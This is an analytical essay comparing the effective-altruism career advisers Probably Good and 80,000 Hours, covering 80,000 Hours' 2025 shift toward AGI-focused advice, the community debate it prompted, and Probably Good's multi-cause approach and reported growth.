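# Probably Good and the case for career advice across many causes rather than AI alone

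## 80,000 Hours and its decision to concentrate on AI

Probably Good is a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers, whichever of many problems they choose to work on. People usually compare it with 80,000 Hours, an older and larger adviser, because Probably Good's founders presented it as more generalist in *Introducing Probably Good* (2020), and because 80,000 Hours has since put its active effort into AI.

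80,000 Hours is named after the number of working hours in an average career. It publishes research and a podcast, runs a job board and gives free one-to-one advice. Like Probably Good, it came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good.

### How effective altruists rank causes

A cause area is a broad problem to work on, such as global health, factory farming or the risks from AI. Effective altruists try to rank causes by how much good one more person or one more dollar would do in each. 80,000 Hours set out the usual test in *A framework for comparing global problems*. The test covers a problem's scale, neglectedness and solvability (often called tractability), and then how well the problem suits the person choosing.

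Multiplying the first three factors gives the good done per extra person, because the middle terms cancel. Scale is the good that comes from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage increase that one extra person represents.

The case for concentrating on AI rests largely on neglectedness. 80,000 Hours (2026) estimates that a few thousand people work on the problem, compared with millions on conventional social issues. One recruit enlarges a field of 3,000 people a thousand times more, in proportion, than a field of three million. People disagree most about scale, because it depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much future generations count. 80,000 Hours gives future generations a great deal of weight and accepts longtermism, the view that improving the long-term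 future is a key moral priority.

Personal fit is how well a person is likely to do in a job compared with others who might do it. *How to find the right career for you*, a chapter in the 2026 edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide, treats fit as a multiplier. It calculates a person's expected impact by multiplying the job's average impact by how well that person would perform relative to the average. It also warns against ever taking a high-impact job that one would be bad at. So even on 80,000 Hours' own account, a cause ranking isn't enough to determine what any one person should do, though advisers differ on how far fit can outweigh cause.

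Being cause-impartial means judging all causes by one standard. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Cause neutrality* gives the example of a donor who should not fund dementia research just because a relative had dementia, if the money would do more good elsewhere. An impartial adviser can judge every cause this way and still back only one. Cause pluralism is a policy of advising people on how to do well within several causes instead of steering them towards the top-ranked one.

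80,000 Hours claims to be impartial but does not claim to be pluralist. Its history gives the claim of impartiality some support. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, co-founder Benjamin Todd recounts how he and the organisation focused on global health at first, and came to pandemics and AI by looking for problems that were big, solvable and neglected. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours promises to change course again if AI stops being the most pressing problem.

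### The shift of March 2025

80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk first since 2016, but for years its work followed that ranking only loosely. Its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, while only about 12 of the 38 episodes on its main podcast feed in 2024 were mainly about AI. In March 2025 its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. His post, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, is nearly identical to *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, published on the organisation's own site.

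Bowerman gave three reasons for the decision. AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms around AI had not yet settled, so people who acted soon could still influence them. And 80,000 Hours had a chance to help more people do so while there was still time.

Bowerman based the 2030 date partly on the views of insiders at AI companies and the aggregate forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site. A commenter objected that an AI model could satisfy the Metaculus question by passing a few tests, such as coding benchmarks and putting together a model car, without being able to replace a human knowledge worker. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said it was there mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. This concession weakens the forecast as evidence, but it weakens the overall argument less,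 because the argument requires AGI by 2030 to be plausible, not likely, and the stakes to be very high.

The practical changes varied by programme, because narrowing the focus has greater drawbacks in some than in others. A writer working on an article about global health could spend that time on AI, so 80,000 Hours told readers to expect no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, and little or no research into careers outside AI. It interpreted the subject broadly, however. Staff would ask how much each piece of work helped AI go better, which left room for topics such as biosecurity, where AI increases the danger.

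Adding a job listing takes little away from anything else, so the job board kept listing non-AI roles, but with a higher bar. Conor Barnes, who works on the board, said in a comment on Bowerman's post that this would mostly affect global health, animal welfare and climate roles, and mostly through how much time staff spent looking for them. The podcast team tentatively expected about 80% of its releases over the next two years to be about AI. Advising needed to change least because the advisers' preferences about whom to speak to already fit the focus on AI.

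80,000 Hours kept its existing articles and recordings online but warned that it might feature the non-AI ones less prominently. It also went ahead with a book version of its general career guide. It said it was glad that Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good were in the field for people who wanted help elsewhere.

80,000 Hours still did not think that everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI, and it told readers to consider their own situation and fit. It accepted that its decision would leave other causes more neglected, and it described the strategy as "taking a bet" that might not pay off. It expected some people to disagree because they thought AGI was further away or less dangerous, and others because they had more faith in an adviser that covers many causes, whatever they thought about AI. Some of the critics held the second view while agreeing that AI is the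 top problem.

### Objections and replies

Zach Groff, who was working on AI full time, was one of them. In a comment on Bowerman's post, Groff cited a survey in which about 30% of self-identified effective altruists said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause. Groff added that most effective altruists have a top cause other than existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Another commenter, Rocky, thought newer and smaller projects could not soon replace a multi-cause adviser that had spent thirteen years refining its work and building its search ranking and people's trust. Romain, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, said they had found 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good with a career and would have skipped a site about AI. Years later, Romain was giving the largest share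 of a year's donations to AI work.

Romain's story is one case, and the survey's respondents had to imagine a past that didn't happen, but both suggest the same conclusion, and the staff largely conceded the drawback. Arden Koehler, who leads the website, thought the audience could plausibly shrink. She judged this worthwhile because careers differ so much in impact, and hoped that urgency would attract new people, including older ones. Chana Messinger, then new to the staff, called the loss of newcomers to effective altruism "definitely a hit". Bowerman replied that the purpose of 80,000 Hours is to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into EA. Nick Laing, a critic in the same thread, answered that it brings a great many people into EA anyway. Laing seems right about that, and Bowerman's reply about the organisation's purpose didn't address the objection, which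 was about its effects.

Several people asked why the AI work couldn't have a separate brand, so that a broad career service could keep the old name. Koehler replied that the team was still considering a separate website but leaned slightly against it, and that a new organisation would take too long to set up. Her main reason was that a cause-impartial organisation should tell its existing audience which problem it thinks is most pressing, and she felt the site was failing to convey how soon AGI might arrive.

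Two commenters outside the staff disagreed about the decision. One argued that at least one EA organisation should give career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours should be the one because of its record and reputation. The other argued that at least one organisation should be giving excellent advice on AI careers right now, and that only 80,000 Hours could do so quickly. If both are right, the choice depends on which gap would do more harm over the next one to three years and which one somebody else could fill more easily. The answer to the second question depends partly on how good Probably Good is.

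University groups had a more immediate problem. Noah, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said the group there ended its introductory programme by asking participants to sign up for an 80,000 Hours advising call. The organisers had presented these calls as good for all kinds of EA careers, and were already uneasy about how much the advice leaned towards AI. Another commenter felt that sending people there now would be "a bit of a bait and switch", since the advice would always lead to AI. Messinger hoped that stating the focus plainly would let people opt in or out. Another staff reply under Bowerman's post suggested offering students a choice of advisers and adding caveats when recommending 80,000 Hours.

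One reader thought the announcement was an improvement in this respect, because an adviser with strong views about where its advice leads should be open about them. Openness deals with the deception, but it doesn't help a student who hasn't picked a cause and wants an adviser that doesn't favor one.

Groff also worried that putting existential risk first seems to require longtermism, perhaps an extreme form of it. Others replied that people don't need a theory about future generations to want to avoid being killed by AI. That is true, but Groff's supporters were asking whether, if only the near term counts, an extra person does more good working on AI than on factory farming or malaria. Koehler thought the risks were high enough to put first without extreme views, though doing so might require caring somewhat about people who don't exist yet. Neither side gave numbers that would settle the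 question.

One commenter asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its broader focus if short timelines proved wrong. The trigger might be AI investment falling below a stated sum, or models failing a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had partly addressed this in its announcement, saying it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong and would have "a reasonably high threshold" for changing the overall approach. In its 2026 strategy, it again promises to follow the evidence but gives no date or benchmark.

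### The position in 2026

80,000 Hours has already revised the forecast behind its shift once. Until January 2026, the announcement on its website referred to AGI by 2030. It now refers to AGI within the next decade, and 80,000 Hours explains in a footnote that it puts more probability on 2030 to 2035 than on the years before 2030, but no more than half on either period. Keeping the focus on AI is consistent with this change, since most of the argument still holds if AGI arrives a few years later. But the revision shows why somebody might want 80,000 Hours to put in writing the conditions under which it would reverse its decision.

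AI systems have meanwhile improved quickly. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, Todd estimated that the length of tasks AI can do was growing perhaps as much as eightfold a year. If that is roughly right, it strengthens the premise that AGI could come soon, but it doesn't establish how dangerous AGI would be or whether a careers adviser should drop other causes to prepare for it.

80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* of March 2026 reports that the organisation had also grown, to 50 staff, and that a survey of 91 employers had found around 181 new placements through its job board. Its advisers aimed to hold roughly 300 calls in the first quarter, while its newsletter goes to more than 500,000 people. Its publications therefore reach far more people than its advisers do.

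The largest of those publications is Todd's revised career guide, which Penguin Random House published in May 2026 as *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. It has two new chapters on AI. Todd said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that month that he meant it to give people general frameworks for choosing a career "no matter their view on causes". His own judgements about which causes matter most take up a fairly small part of the book.

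In the same interview, Todd described three futures. In one, the AI companies are right, AI starts doing AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows around 2028 to 2030. In another, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the last, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

Todd disagreed with people who conclude that everyone should act as if the shortest timeline were true, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's help would count most. His counterexample is a student who might not have graduated by 2029, but who might be able to help ten or a hundred times more after ten years of working up through government. As people wait, their ability to help grows, but the field gets more crowded and each contribution counts for less. Todd put the best year for impact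 where the curves for ability and for the value of each contribution cross. Strictly, if impact is the product of the two, it peaks when ability is growing by the same percentage as the value of each contribution is shrinking, but the advice is much the same. Younger people should generally aim at the medium timeline, and established people, who have less to gain from further preparation, can concentrate on the short one. Qureshi (2026), who hosted the episode, summed this up as "not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline".

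80,000 Hours is firmer about the choice of problem than about timing. Its strategy puts the issues arising from advanced AI first "by a considerable margin". In August 2026 its front page, *We’ll help you find a role that shapes the future*, told visitors that their choice of problem is "probably the largest factor" in how much good they can do. In the career guide, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that choosing the right problem could raise a person's impact more than a hundredfold. This is the organisation's own estimate, and it is at least as uncertain as the ranking it rests on, which the front page labels "uncertain!".

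That ranking still places factory farming fifth, after power-seeking AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics and great power conflict. In November 2026 the 80,000 Hours menu also linked to profiles of global health and climate change, and to an automated AI career adviser open to anyone. Calls with a human adviser are harder to get. The front page offers them to people interested in helping advanced AI go well, and the selection criteria favour applicants who want to work on AI risks or on problems that AI makes worse.

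## Why Probably Good was founded and the case it made

Probably Good was a response to gaps that 80,000 Hours had pointed out five years before 80,000 Hours put its active effort into AI. In *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)*, Todd (2020) explained that the organisation couldn't offer every careers service the movement needed and hoped other groups would offer the rest. 80,000 Hours aimed to spend at least half its effort on English speakers aged 20 to 35 who might enter a priority path, a career it lists among the most valuable for people who suit it.

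That left out many people, and 80,000 Hours named several groups: those interested in global health or factory farming, those over 35 or under 20, those who wanted advice for non-English-speaking countries, and those who could move to a better career but not to a priority path. Its advisers could speak to only about 20% of applicants, and almost all of those they chose had at least a 5% chance of succeeding in a priority path or something close to it.

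The gaps mattered more because 80,000 Hours had become the most common way into effective altruism. In a comment on the post, a former community organiser recalled someone who wanted career coaching and so "pretended to be super interested in AI". The organiser wanted 80,000 Hours to be more impartial, and pointed out that civil servants advise ministers impartially while holding political views of their own. Todd replied that 80,000 Hours would lose one of the most informative parts of its advice if it stopped ranking causes. He would rather have careers advice on each cause, such as global poverty or animal welfare, come from people who prioritise that cause. The founders of Probably Good instead tried having a single adviser cover many causes.

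### The founding

Omer and Sella Nevo are brothers who helped found Effective Altruism Israel and spent several years giving career advice there. Omer had co-founded and run a start-up called Neowize. Sella led Google's flood forecasting work and taught applied ethics at Tel Aviv University. As organisers, they had noticed that effective altruist organisations increasingly focused on careers in a few countries, while people elsewhere had very little guidance.

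After reading about the gaps, the brothers contacted 80,000 Hours. Two of its staff, Brenton Mayer and Michelle Hutchinson, were among those who advised them. Hutchinson (2022) later wrote in *80k would be happy to see more projects in the careers space* that people hold back from starting such projects for fear of intruding on someone else's work. Omer Nevo commented that he and his brother had worried about this, and that everyone at 80,000 Hours had been "incredibly supportive".

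The Effective Altruism Forum's *Probably Good* entry dates the public announcement to 6 November 2020. In *Introducing Probably Good*, the brothers called their approach complementary to that of 80,000 Hours. They promised to refer people to 80,000 Hours, or to a specialist such as Animal Advocacy Careers, when either would suit them better. They planned to start with written guidance and a few one-to-one conversations. They also planned to revive career profiles that 80,000 Hours had stopped updating. People still sought out these profiles despite what the brothers called a "scary disclaimer" about the profiles' age.

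Probably Good launched its first website on 1 March 2021, a couple of months later than planned. It described the site as a minimal viable product that was "not even viable yet". The site contained the beginning of a career guide and profiles of two paths, nonprofit entrepreneurship and development economics.

### Three principles

The founders committed to optimising for impact, to agnosticism and to an experimental approach. Optimising for impact means neither the organisation nor the people it advises should settle for "just doing good" when evidence and careful analysis could show them how to do more. This separates Probably Good from an ordinary careers service for people who'd like a worthwhile job.

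Agnosticism is the principle that distinguishes Probably Good from 80,000 Hours. When a recommendation depends on an unresolved moral or factual question, Probably Good promises to explain which assumptions make the career promising and which don't. In a profile of development economics, for example, it would explain that the path looks good mainly to people who care most about the near term, and that its long-term value is unclear.

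The founders did not intend to be agnostic where there is well-established empirical evidence or a consensus in the relevant profession or academic field. For example, an adviser could stay neutral on how much weight future generations deserve, but would still accept that vaccines work.

Deciding which causes are plausible enough to cover is harder. Sella Nevo provisionally counted any cause that a non-negligible share of effective altruists found promising. When a commenter asked about psychedelics, anti-ageing research and macroeconomic policy, Nevo said that all three could qualify. This test is convenient but slightly circular, since effective altruists got many of their views about causes from the movement's own advisers. Nevo admitted that it didn't give a well-defined scope and would probably change. The founders also listed "How do we define and maintain a consistent agnostic worldview?"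 among their open questions.

The founders' experimental approach meant they would criticise their own strategies and drop the ones that failed, including those in the announcement. Offering some help in many areas was partly an experiment to learn which causes had the most unmet demand, and they said they might specialise later. Another possibility was to become a "router" that helps people with their first decisions and then passes them on to experts in a particular field.

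### People who won't change cause

Many people who want to do good have already settled on a cause, or have training that is of little use for a different one. Others can't leave their country or city. One commenter on the announcement wanted a strategy for having an impact without moving, and felt that 80,000 Hours assumed everyone would go to San Francisco or London. An adviser can still help these people choose a better job within those limits.

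Pablo, another commenter, described this as "relative optimization in a much larger space" rather than absolute optimisation within a small group. The founders agreed and framed it as a question of elasticity, or how readily people change their plans in response to advice. They expected people to change jobs within a cause much more readily than they change causes. They also expected this difference to be larger for careers than for donations, because it takes an epidemiologist far longer to become a machine learning researcher than it takes a donor to redirect money.

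This argument holds under any ranking of causes. Even if AI were the top cause by a wide margin, it would still be worth helping a committed malaria researcher do better malaria research. But a broad adviser may also attract people who would otherwise have moved to the top cause. Suppose its advice doubles the good each person does, while moving to the top cause would have multiplied it by a hundred, roughly the size of gap that 80,000 Hours thinks possible. For someone who now does one unit of good, the advice adds one unit and the move would add 99. Diverting about one person in a hundred would then cancel the gain from everyone else. If the gap were tenfold, the adviser could divert about one person in nine before it did net harm.

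So the argument is strong only for people who really are unwilling to switch causes. The founders knew that some people might only seem unwilling, and their promise to refer suitable people to 80,000 Hours is a sensible response. But this depends on advisers correctly judging who might switch.

### Disagreement about the ranking

In their next argument, the founders did question the ranking. They pointed to a disagreement among effective altruists. Some favour measurable interventions and distrust speculative work, while others favour a "hits-based" approach, backing long shots because the rare successes could be enormous. The founders thought this disagreement was arguably the crux of comparisons between global health and preventing existential catastrophes.

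Anyone who simply maximises expected value should choose a research project with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a hundred million lives over a health programme that will reliably save ten, because the project saves a hundred lives in expectation. An empiricist will ask where the one-in-a-million estimate came from, since nobody can run the project enough times to check it. If the true chance is one in a billion, the project saves a tenth of a life in expectation and the health programme is a hundred times better.

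Probably Good added two more general reasons for doubt in an early planning document. One was moral uncertainty, or not knowing which ethical view is correct. The other was the "outside view", which here means treating one's own conclusion as one of many that informed people have reached. Given both, the founders thought it plausible that supporting work in all the leading causes was "incredibly important".

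That doesn't quite follow, because disagreement is a reason to be less confident in a ranking but doesn't make the causes equal. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the optimistic figure for the research project is right should still expect it to save at least 25 lives, against ten for the health programme. Getting from disagreement to cause pluralism requires a further premise, such as that guesses about tiny probabilities deserve much less weight than ordinary evidence, or that an adviser shouldn't settle a moral question for someone else. Both premises are respectable, but neither is obviously true.

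The founders also said that for many people in global health, and for many in existential risk, a career in their own field is their most promising option. Personal fit could make this true even if one field is much more important than the other, but then the argument depends mainly on fit, and disagreement about which field is more important adds little to it.

Agnosticism has a practical advantage. Hutchinson, commenting on the 80,000 Hours post about gaps, said her most productive advising conversations were likely to be with people who broadly agreed with her about whose welfare matters, though she was much less certain about how best to help those whose welfare does. If advisers generally work best with people who share their values, somebody who gives little weight to future generations may get better help elsewhere. By showing the assumptions, Probably Good also keeps some of the information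 Todd feared losing. Readers can still learn that a career looks weak on longtermist assumptions, though they have to decide for themselves whether to accept them.

### A way into priority paths

The founders also thought broad advice might eventually produce a net gain in people entering the careers that 80,000 Hours recommends, which would make it worthwhile even to someone who cares only about filling those careers. Some people might suit one of these careers later but not yet, perhaps because they are committed to working on climate change or aren't willing to move abroad. An easier first change could get them used to comparing options by impact, and they might then consider a bigger one. This argument accepts the existing ranking, so it would hold even if AI were the top cause, as would the argument about people who won't change cause.

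This claim is empirical, and in 2020 there was little evidence for it. Probably Good noted that most local effective altruism groups take an open and agnostic approach and also do most of the direct outreach, and called this "at least suggestive". But groups could all use that approach because it is pleasant or because other groups do, rather than because it works. The founders also cited the movement's 2018 survey, in which more than half of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. This is good evidence that career advice brings people in, but it gives little reason to think the advice has to be agnostic, because 80,000 Hours had been ranking causes for years.

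People might also take the easy first step and stop there. The founders admitted that the overall effect "remains to be seen" and planned to measure it.

### A reader set on global health

Jack, a commenter on the announcement, asked whether Probably Good's advisers would simply help someone who wanted to work on global health, or first check that the person understood why some effective altruists don't prioritise it.

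Sella Nevo replied that it would depend on how the person arrived. Probably Good's recommended process for choosing a career would include questions such as whether people in distant countries, animals and future generations deserve moral concern, so a reader who followed it would have to consider whether global health was the right cause. Someone who went straight to the development economics profile would find mostly material about that field. The profile would include a note that the path's long-term value is unclear, with links to further reading, but readers would not be pressed to reconsider the cause.

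Conversations with advisers would work similarly. The adviser would recommend the material on comparing causes but would still help someone who only had a narrower question. Nevo added that demand would probably exceed supply, and that advisers might then favour applicants who were pursuing every way to have more impact. Advisers would strongly recommend that people with no cause in mind read about how to choose one. Probably Good would try harder to persuade people whose cause didn't seem at all compatible with effective altruism, but they would not have to agree to get help.

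This seems a reasonable compromise, but Probably Good would do the least to challenge readers who go straight to a profile, and they have probably thought the least about other causes. If the founders were right that people become more open over time, a note and a few links may be the best way to start. Otherwise, some readers will miss the most important question about their careers because nobody pressed them to consider it.

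### Objections and replies in 2020

Michael, the most persistent questioner in the comments on the announcement, worried that a broad adviser that also brought people into effective altruism might dilute the movement with people who had picked their causes more or less at random and had no interest in comparing them. He feared this would make it harder for the community to coordinate and to attract the thoughtful newcomers it most wanted.

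Omer Nevo answered that Probably Good would be no broader than the movement's existing conferences and charity evaluators, and that it would not accept conclusions people had reached in "shoddy" ways. Michael replied that this conflicted somewhat with the plan to welcome people who didn't yet accept cause neutrality, since some of them never would. Nevo distinguished careless reasoning from honest reasoning that is still incomplete, and said that advisers would have too few slots to give any to doubtful cases. He also said that Probably Good would not market itself or try to grow for the first few months, so any harm would be small. That was a good answer for 2020, but it protects the movement only while Probably Good stays small.

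Manuel, who had helped about 30 people plan their careers, thought advice on everything would be shallow. He argued that good career advice is hard to give because the best paths are complex and change often, so the founders should begin with one country, cause or profession and expand later. Todd had given similar advice to anyone starting a careers organisation. He thought 80,000 Hours had begun by doing too many things, and said it still had only about 14 staff for six priority areas.

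Sella Nevo replied that Probably Good would rely on experts rather than its own knowledge. It required interviews with at least seven experts in a field before giving high-confidence advice, and at least three for articles it marked as low-confidence. It would also focus on teaching people how to investigate the options in their own country or field, rather than trying to supply all the answers. The brothers had also, in a sense, already started narrow, with their years of advising in Israel.

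The interviews guard against ignorance, but they don't give the team more capacity. Readers were already complaining that many of 80,000 Hours' pages were out of date, and a much smaller team was now proposing to take over some of the neglected ones. The first website covered only two careers, so the founders followed Manuel's advice more closely than their announcement suggested.

In *Towards better EA career advice*, an earlier discussion on the Forum, a defender of narrower advice had argued that nobody else was offering such advice, while there was already plenty of general careers advice. This is true of advice on how to get a job, but much less true of advice on which jobs do the most good within global health or climate policy. One commenter on the announcement, who had interviewed members of the movement, said consistent comparisons of different jobs and causes were very rare.

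The liveliest argument was about the name. Michael thought "Probably Good" didn't make clear that the organisation gave career advice, and that it suggested "settling for something decent". Someone else said they would be embarrassed to refer people to an organisation with that name. Another reader took the 75 upvotes on Michael's comment as strong evidence that the name put people off. The upvotes are weaker evidence than that reader thought, because people also upvote comments for being thoughtful, and Forum regulars were only part of the intended audience.

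Omer Nevo liked the double meaning of the name Probably Good, since the advice was supposed to be good in quality and to lead to moral good, with some uncertainty about both. He and his brother tested the name on people without saying it was for their own project, and it did better than the alternatives. His main reason for defending it was that it reduced false certainty. He worried more that people would follow the advice without enough thought than that they would think it was low quality.

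He had some grounds for this. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020), a critic who thought the organisation's advice was generally good still worried that people would "take it as gospel". 80,000 Hours had repeatedly told its readers how uncertain it was, without much success. Nevo had also found in his own advising that he had to set expectations in the first few minutes, because they were very hard to correct half an hour later. People see a name before they read any disclaimer, though Nevo doubted that the name would make much difference either way. He offered to change it if the feedback stayed bad, but Probably Good has kept it.

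## How Probably Good's advice differs in practice, and its results

Probably Good initially sent most newcomers to 80,000 Hours. About six months after launching its first website, it released a beta version with more than twice the content, but still believed the "vast majority" of people would benefit more from finding 80,000 Hours first. It recommended its own site as an extra resource, particularly for people considering a career it had profiled. It wanted to be someone's first introduction only if there was a specific reason to hesitate about 80,000 Hours, such as an aversion to longtermism.

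By May 2023, Probably Good had finished its career guide and was opening applications for one-to-one advising. When a reader asked about its competitive advantage, it replied that it often focused on other causes, especially global health and development, and wanted to reach people from a wider range of countries, worldviews and educational backgrounds. It said the most significant difference in its approach to advice was that it was "a lot more uncertain about things", which affected its recommendations and the careers it was open to.

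In April 2024, Probably Good said this uncertainty led it to give relatively more weight to moral uncertainty and to worldview diversification, which means spreading effort across several reasonable outlooks instead of relying on one. It therefore focused more on information and tools for making career decisions than on final conclusions. It said it had the same goal as 80,000 Hours, and it still tended to direct committed longtermists there because 80,000 Hours had specialised in the causes they cared about.

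Another reader asked how Probably Good differs from 80,000 Hours in May 2026, under *We grew ~10x last year* (2026), Probably Good's summary of its latest impact assessment. This time the answer was mainly that Probably Good covers more causes, helps more kinds of people and offers more services. Uncertainty didn't come up. That makes sense, because 80,000 Hours had narrowed its focus in the meantime, and uncertainty had never been a very clear difference between them. 80,000 Hours also tells its readers that "we're probably wrong in lots of ways", but it acts on its best guess and revises it, while Probably Good tries to be useful to people whose best guess is different.

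### What each adviser offers

A newcomer to the 80,000 Hours front page sees the career guide, then the ranking of problems, then a recommendation to "urgently consider working on making AI go well". Further down, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the ranking may not fit readers' worldviews and encourages them to think the question through themselves.

Probably Good offers a series of articles, each taking about five minutes to read, intended for people who want to make a difference but have never come across tools for thinking strategically about a career. It also has longer material, much of it practical. In 2025, it published guides to getting a job, finding an internship, and working in operations or policy.

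Probably Good still makes judgements about causes despite its agnosticism. In a February post, Probably Good (2026) called farmed animal welfare "one of the most important cause areas out there" and argued that it was highly neglected relative to its enormous scale. 80,000 Hours also rates the problem highly, but Probably Good made its case without ranking farmed animals above or below AI. This approach suits readers who already have firm moral views or who reject the assumptions behind the 80,000 Hours ranking. Readers with no cause in mind have more work to do, because good introductions to several problems don't show which one to choose.

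The two organizations also differ in whom they choose to advise. 80,000 Hours speaks to people at all career stages, mostly between 18 and 45, but its services mostly cover jobs in the US and UK. It looks for applicants who are interested in its priority problems, already know the basic principles of its guide, think analytically about impact, and could excel in a challenging career.

Probably Good relaunched its advising calls in April 2025, a month after 80,000 Hours announced its shift. The calls were open to people at any career stage and covered a range of causes, whether callers had a specific plan or were only starting to explore. A university organiser asked if Probably Good could handle everyone who finished an introductory programme, citing about 13 people a quarter at the University of Chicago. Probably Good said it currently could, and encouraged them all to apply. Groups like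 Chicago's could therefore send it students who hadn't settled on AI, at least while it had room. *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025) reports that Probably Good's capacity had roughly doubled by November.

Another commenter on the relaunch asked whether to go to Probably Good, 80,000 Hours or both. Probably Good advised them to "simply apply to both". It also thanked 80,000 Hours for input that had been "instrumental" in designing the programme.

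The job boards show the difference in causes most clearly. Probably Good at first only linked to other organisations' boards, and it featured the 80,000 Hours board prominently. When it launched its own in May 2024, a commenter asked which jobs it would list that 80,000 Hours wouldn't. Probably Good answered that 80,000 Hours had more roles focused on existential risk or the long-term future, but that its own board already had more in global health and development. It expected to eventually have more in climate change, mental health and aid policy too. Users could also filter by location and salary, which helps people who can't move or need a certain income.

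Probably Good's *We’re scaling our job board to help people find impactful roles* reported in October 2025 that the board had grown to more than 800 roles, about three times the original number. By May 2026 it had more than 1,600. A larger board probably includes more roles of doubtful value, so users can choose to see only a highlighted subset in which Probably Good has more confidence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Probably Good defended listing the other roles too, arguing that one of them may still be someone's best option, depending on their fit, how many people the field can absorb, and who would otherwise take the job.

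In July 2026, an organiser in Cambridge asked how Probably Good's job board fitted in with the others the group recommended. The question was posted under *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, an announcement about a third board. Probably Good's first recommendation was that people interested in AI safety and policy use the 80,000 Hours board, because it had the clearest focus on that area. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours agreed with Probably Good's account and said his team selects roles on the basis that AI may transform society within years, and includes jobs that build skills for later.

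Probably Good also writes a lot about fit, but that doesn't mean it thinks fit matters more than cause. Its November 2025 article on fit is about landing jobs. There, fit means how closely someone's experience, qualifications and preferences match a particular vacancy, and applicants have to demonstrate it to an employer. Probably Good used the word the same way when discussing applicants rejected as overqualified. An employer may worry that a senior manager applying for a junior role has lost touch with hands-on work or will soon leave. This differs from the personal fit that advisers weigh when comparing careers. A person can be an excellent match for a vacancy in a cause where the work does little good.

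### How it treats AI

Probably Good treats AI risk as a cause worth devoting a career to. In *From biosecurity to mental health* (April 2025), it announced an introduction to AI safety and a profile of careers in AI safety and governance, along with new overviews of biosecurity, mental health and economic growth. When it reopened its calls later that month, AISafety.com, which collects resources for people interested in AI safety, updated Probably Good's listing in a directory of advisers.

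In May 2026, Probably Good wrote that AI systems matching or exceeding human intelligence "could very plausibly arrive within the next decade". This is close to the forecast 80,000 Hours now gives. Drawing on work by Forethought, a research organisation, Probably Good recommended considering careers on several problems besides the well-known ones in AI safety. Three of these were that AI could help some groups entrench their power and values, that people increasingly rely on AI for information, and that AI systems might be sentient.

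It explained another of the problems by comparing developing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are helpful, but a few are very dangerous, and nobody can tell which until they are out. If AI greatly speeds up science, it would be like tipping out thousands of balls at once, leaving little time to prepare for the dangerous ones.

So Probably Good's breadth doesn't depend on thinking that advanced AI is far away or harmless. Its remaining disagreement with 80,000 Hours is about emphasis. Readers are less likely to come away feeling that AI is urgent if a site presents AI safety as one overview among many. If the next few years matter as much as 80,000 Hours thinks, this is a real drawback of Probably Good's approach, though a smaller one for readers who would have left a site that was mainly about AI.

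### Growth and reported results

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, had given Probably Good $300,000 by April 2022. In late 2024, it made another grant, which Probably Good called "substantial" in a job advert, to help Probably Good expand. Omer and Sella Nevo moved to a new board, and Itamar Shatz became executive director after what Probably Good called an extensive search. Shatz had joined in 2023 as head of growth. He has a PhD from Cambridge, where he teaches quantitative research methods.

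In its May 2026 assessment, covering roughly the year and a half since the grant, Probably Good reported that it had helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers, with a few months of the evaluation period still to go. This was 17 times as many as in the previous period, which implies a starting point of about five people. The other growth figures also start from small numbers.

| Measure | Latest figure | Reported growth | Implied starting point |
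|---|---|---|---|
| Career transitions | 85+ | 17-fold | about 5 |
| Job-board clicks per year | 150,000+ | 38-fold | about 4,000 |
| Newsletter subscribers | 13,000+ | 29-fold | about 450 |
| LinkedIn followers | 9,000+ | 20-fold | about 450 |

The multiples don't mean much because the base is so small. If Probably Good had missed two transitions in the earlier period, the same 85 would be a 12-fold increase. The multiples also depend on the period chosen. A month before the assessment, Probably Good's *Launching a massively improved version of our job board* (2026) reported that use of the board had grown more than fivefold over twelve months. The 38-fold figure probably reflects an earlier period when the board had only just opened.

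The absolute numbers are more useful. An increase from about five transitions to 85 is large for a small organisation, even if some of it comes from keeping better records. Probably Good also counted more than 190 people who had changed their career plans, and more than 380 who had together taken about 1,100 smaller steps, such as volunteering, donating or learning a skill. Its advisers had held more than 500 calls after it stopped its advising programme and rebuilt it almost from scratch. If all 85 transitions had come from advising, that would be about one for every six calls, but some presumably came from the job board or the written guides.

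Probably Good had also tried headhunting and group workshops. It sent employers more than 240 referrals for 11 roles and ran 18 workshops with more than 380 participants. It then paused both programmes so that its advisers, who had been running them very part-time, could concentrate on calls.

Many of the people Probably Good helps may never tell it what happened. It repeatedly asks users of its job board to write in if they find a job through it, and asks employers to list it on application forms among the places candidates might have heard about a role. Links from the board now carry a tag that lets employers see which applications came through it. These methods will miss some successes, and they can also count jobs that people would have found on another board.

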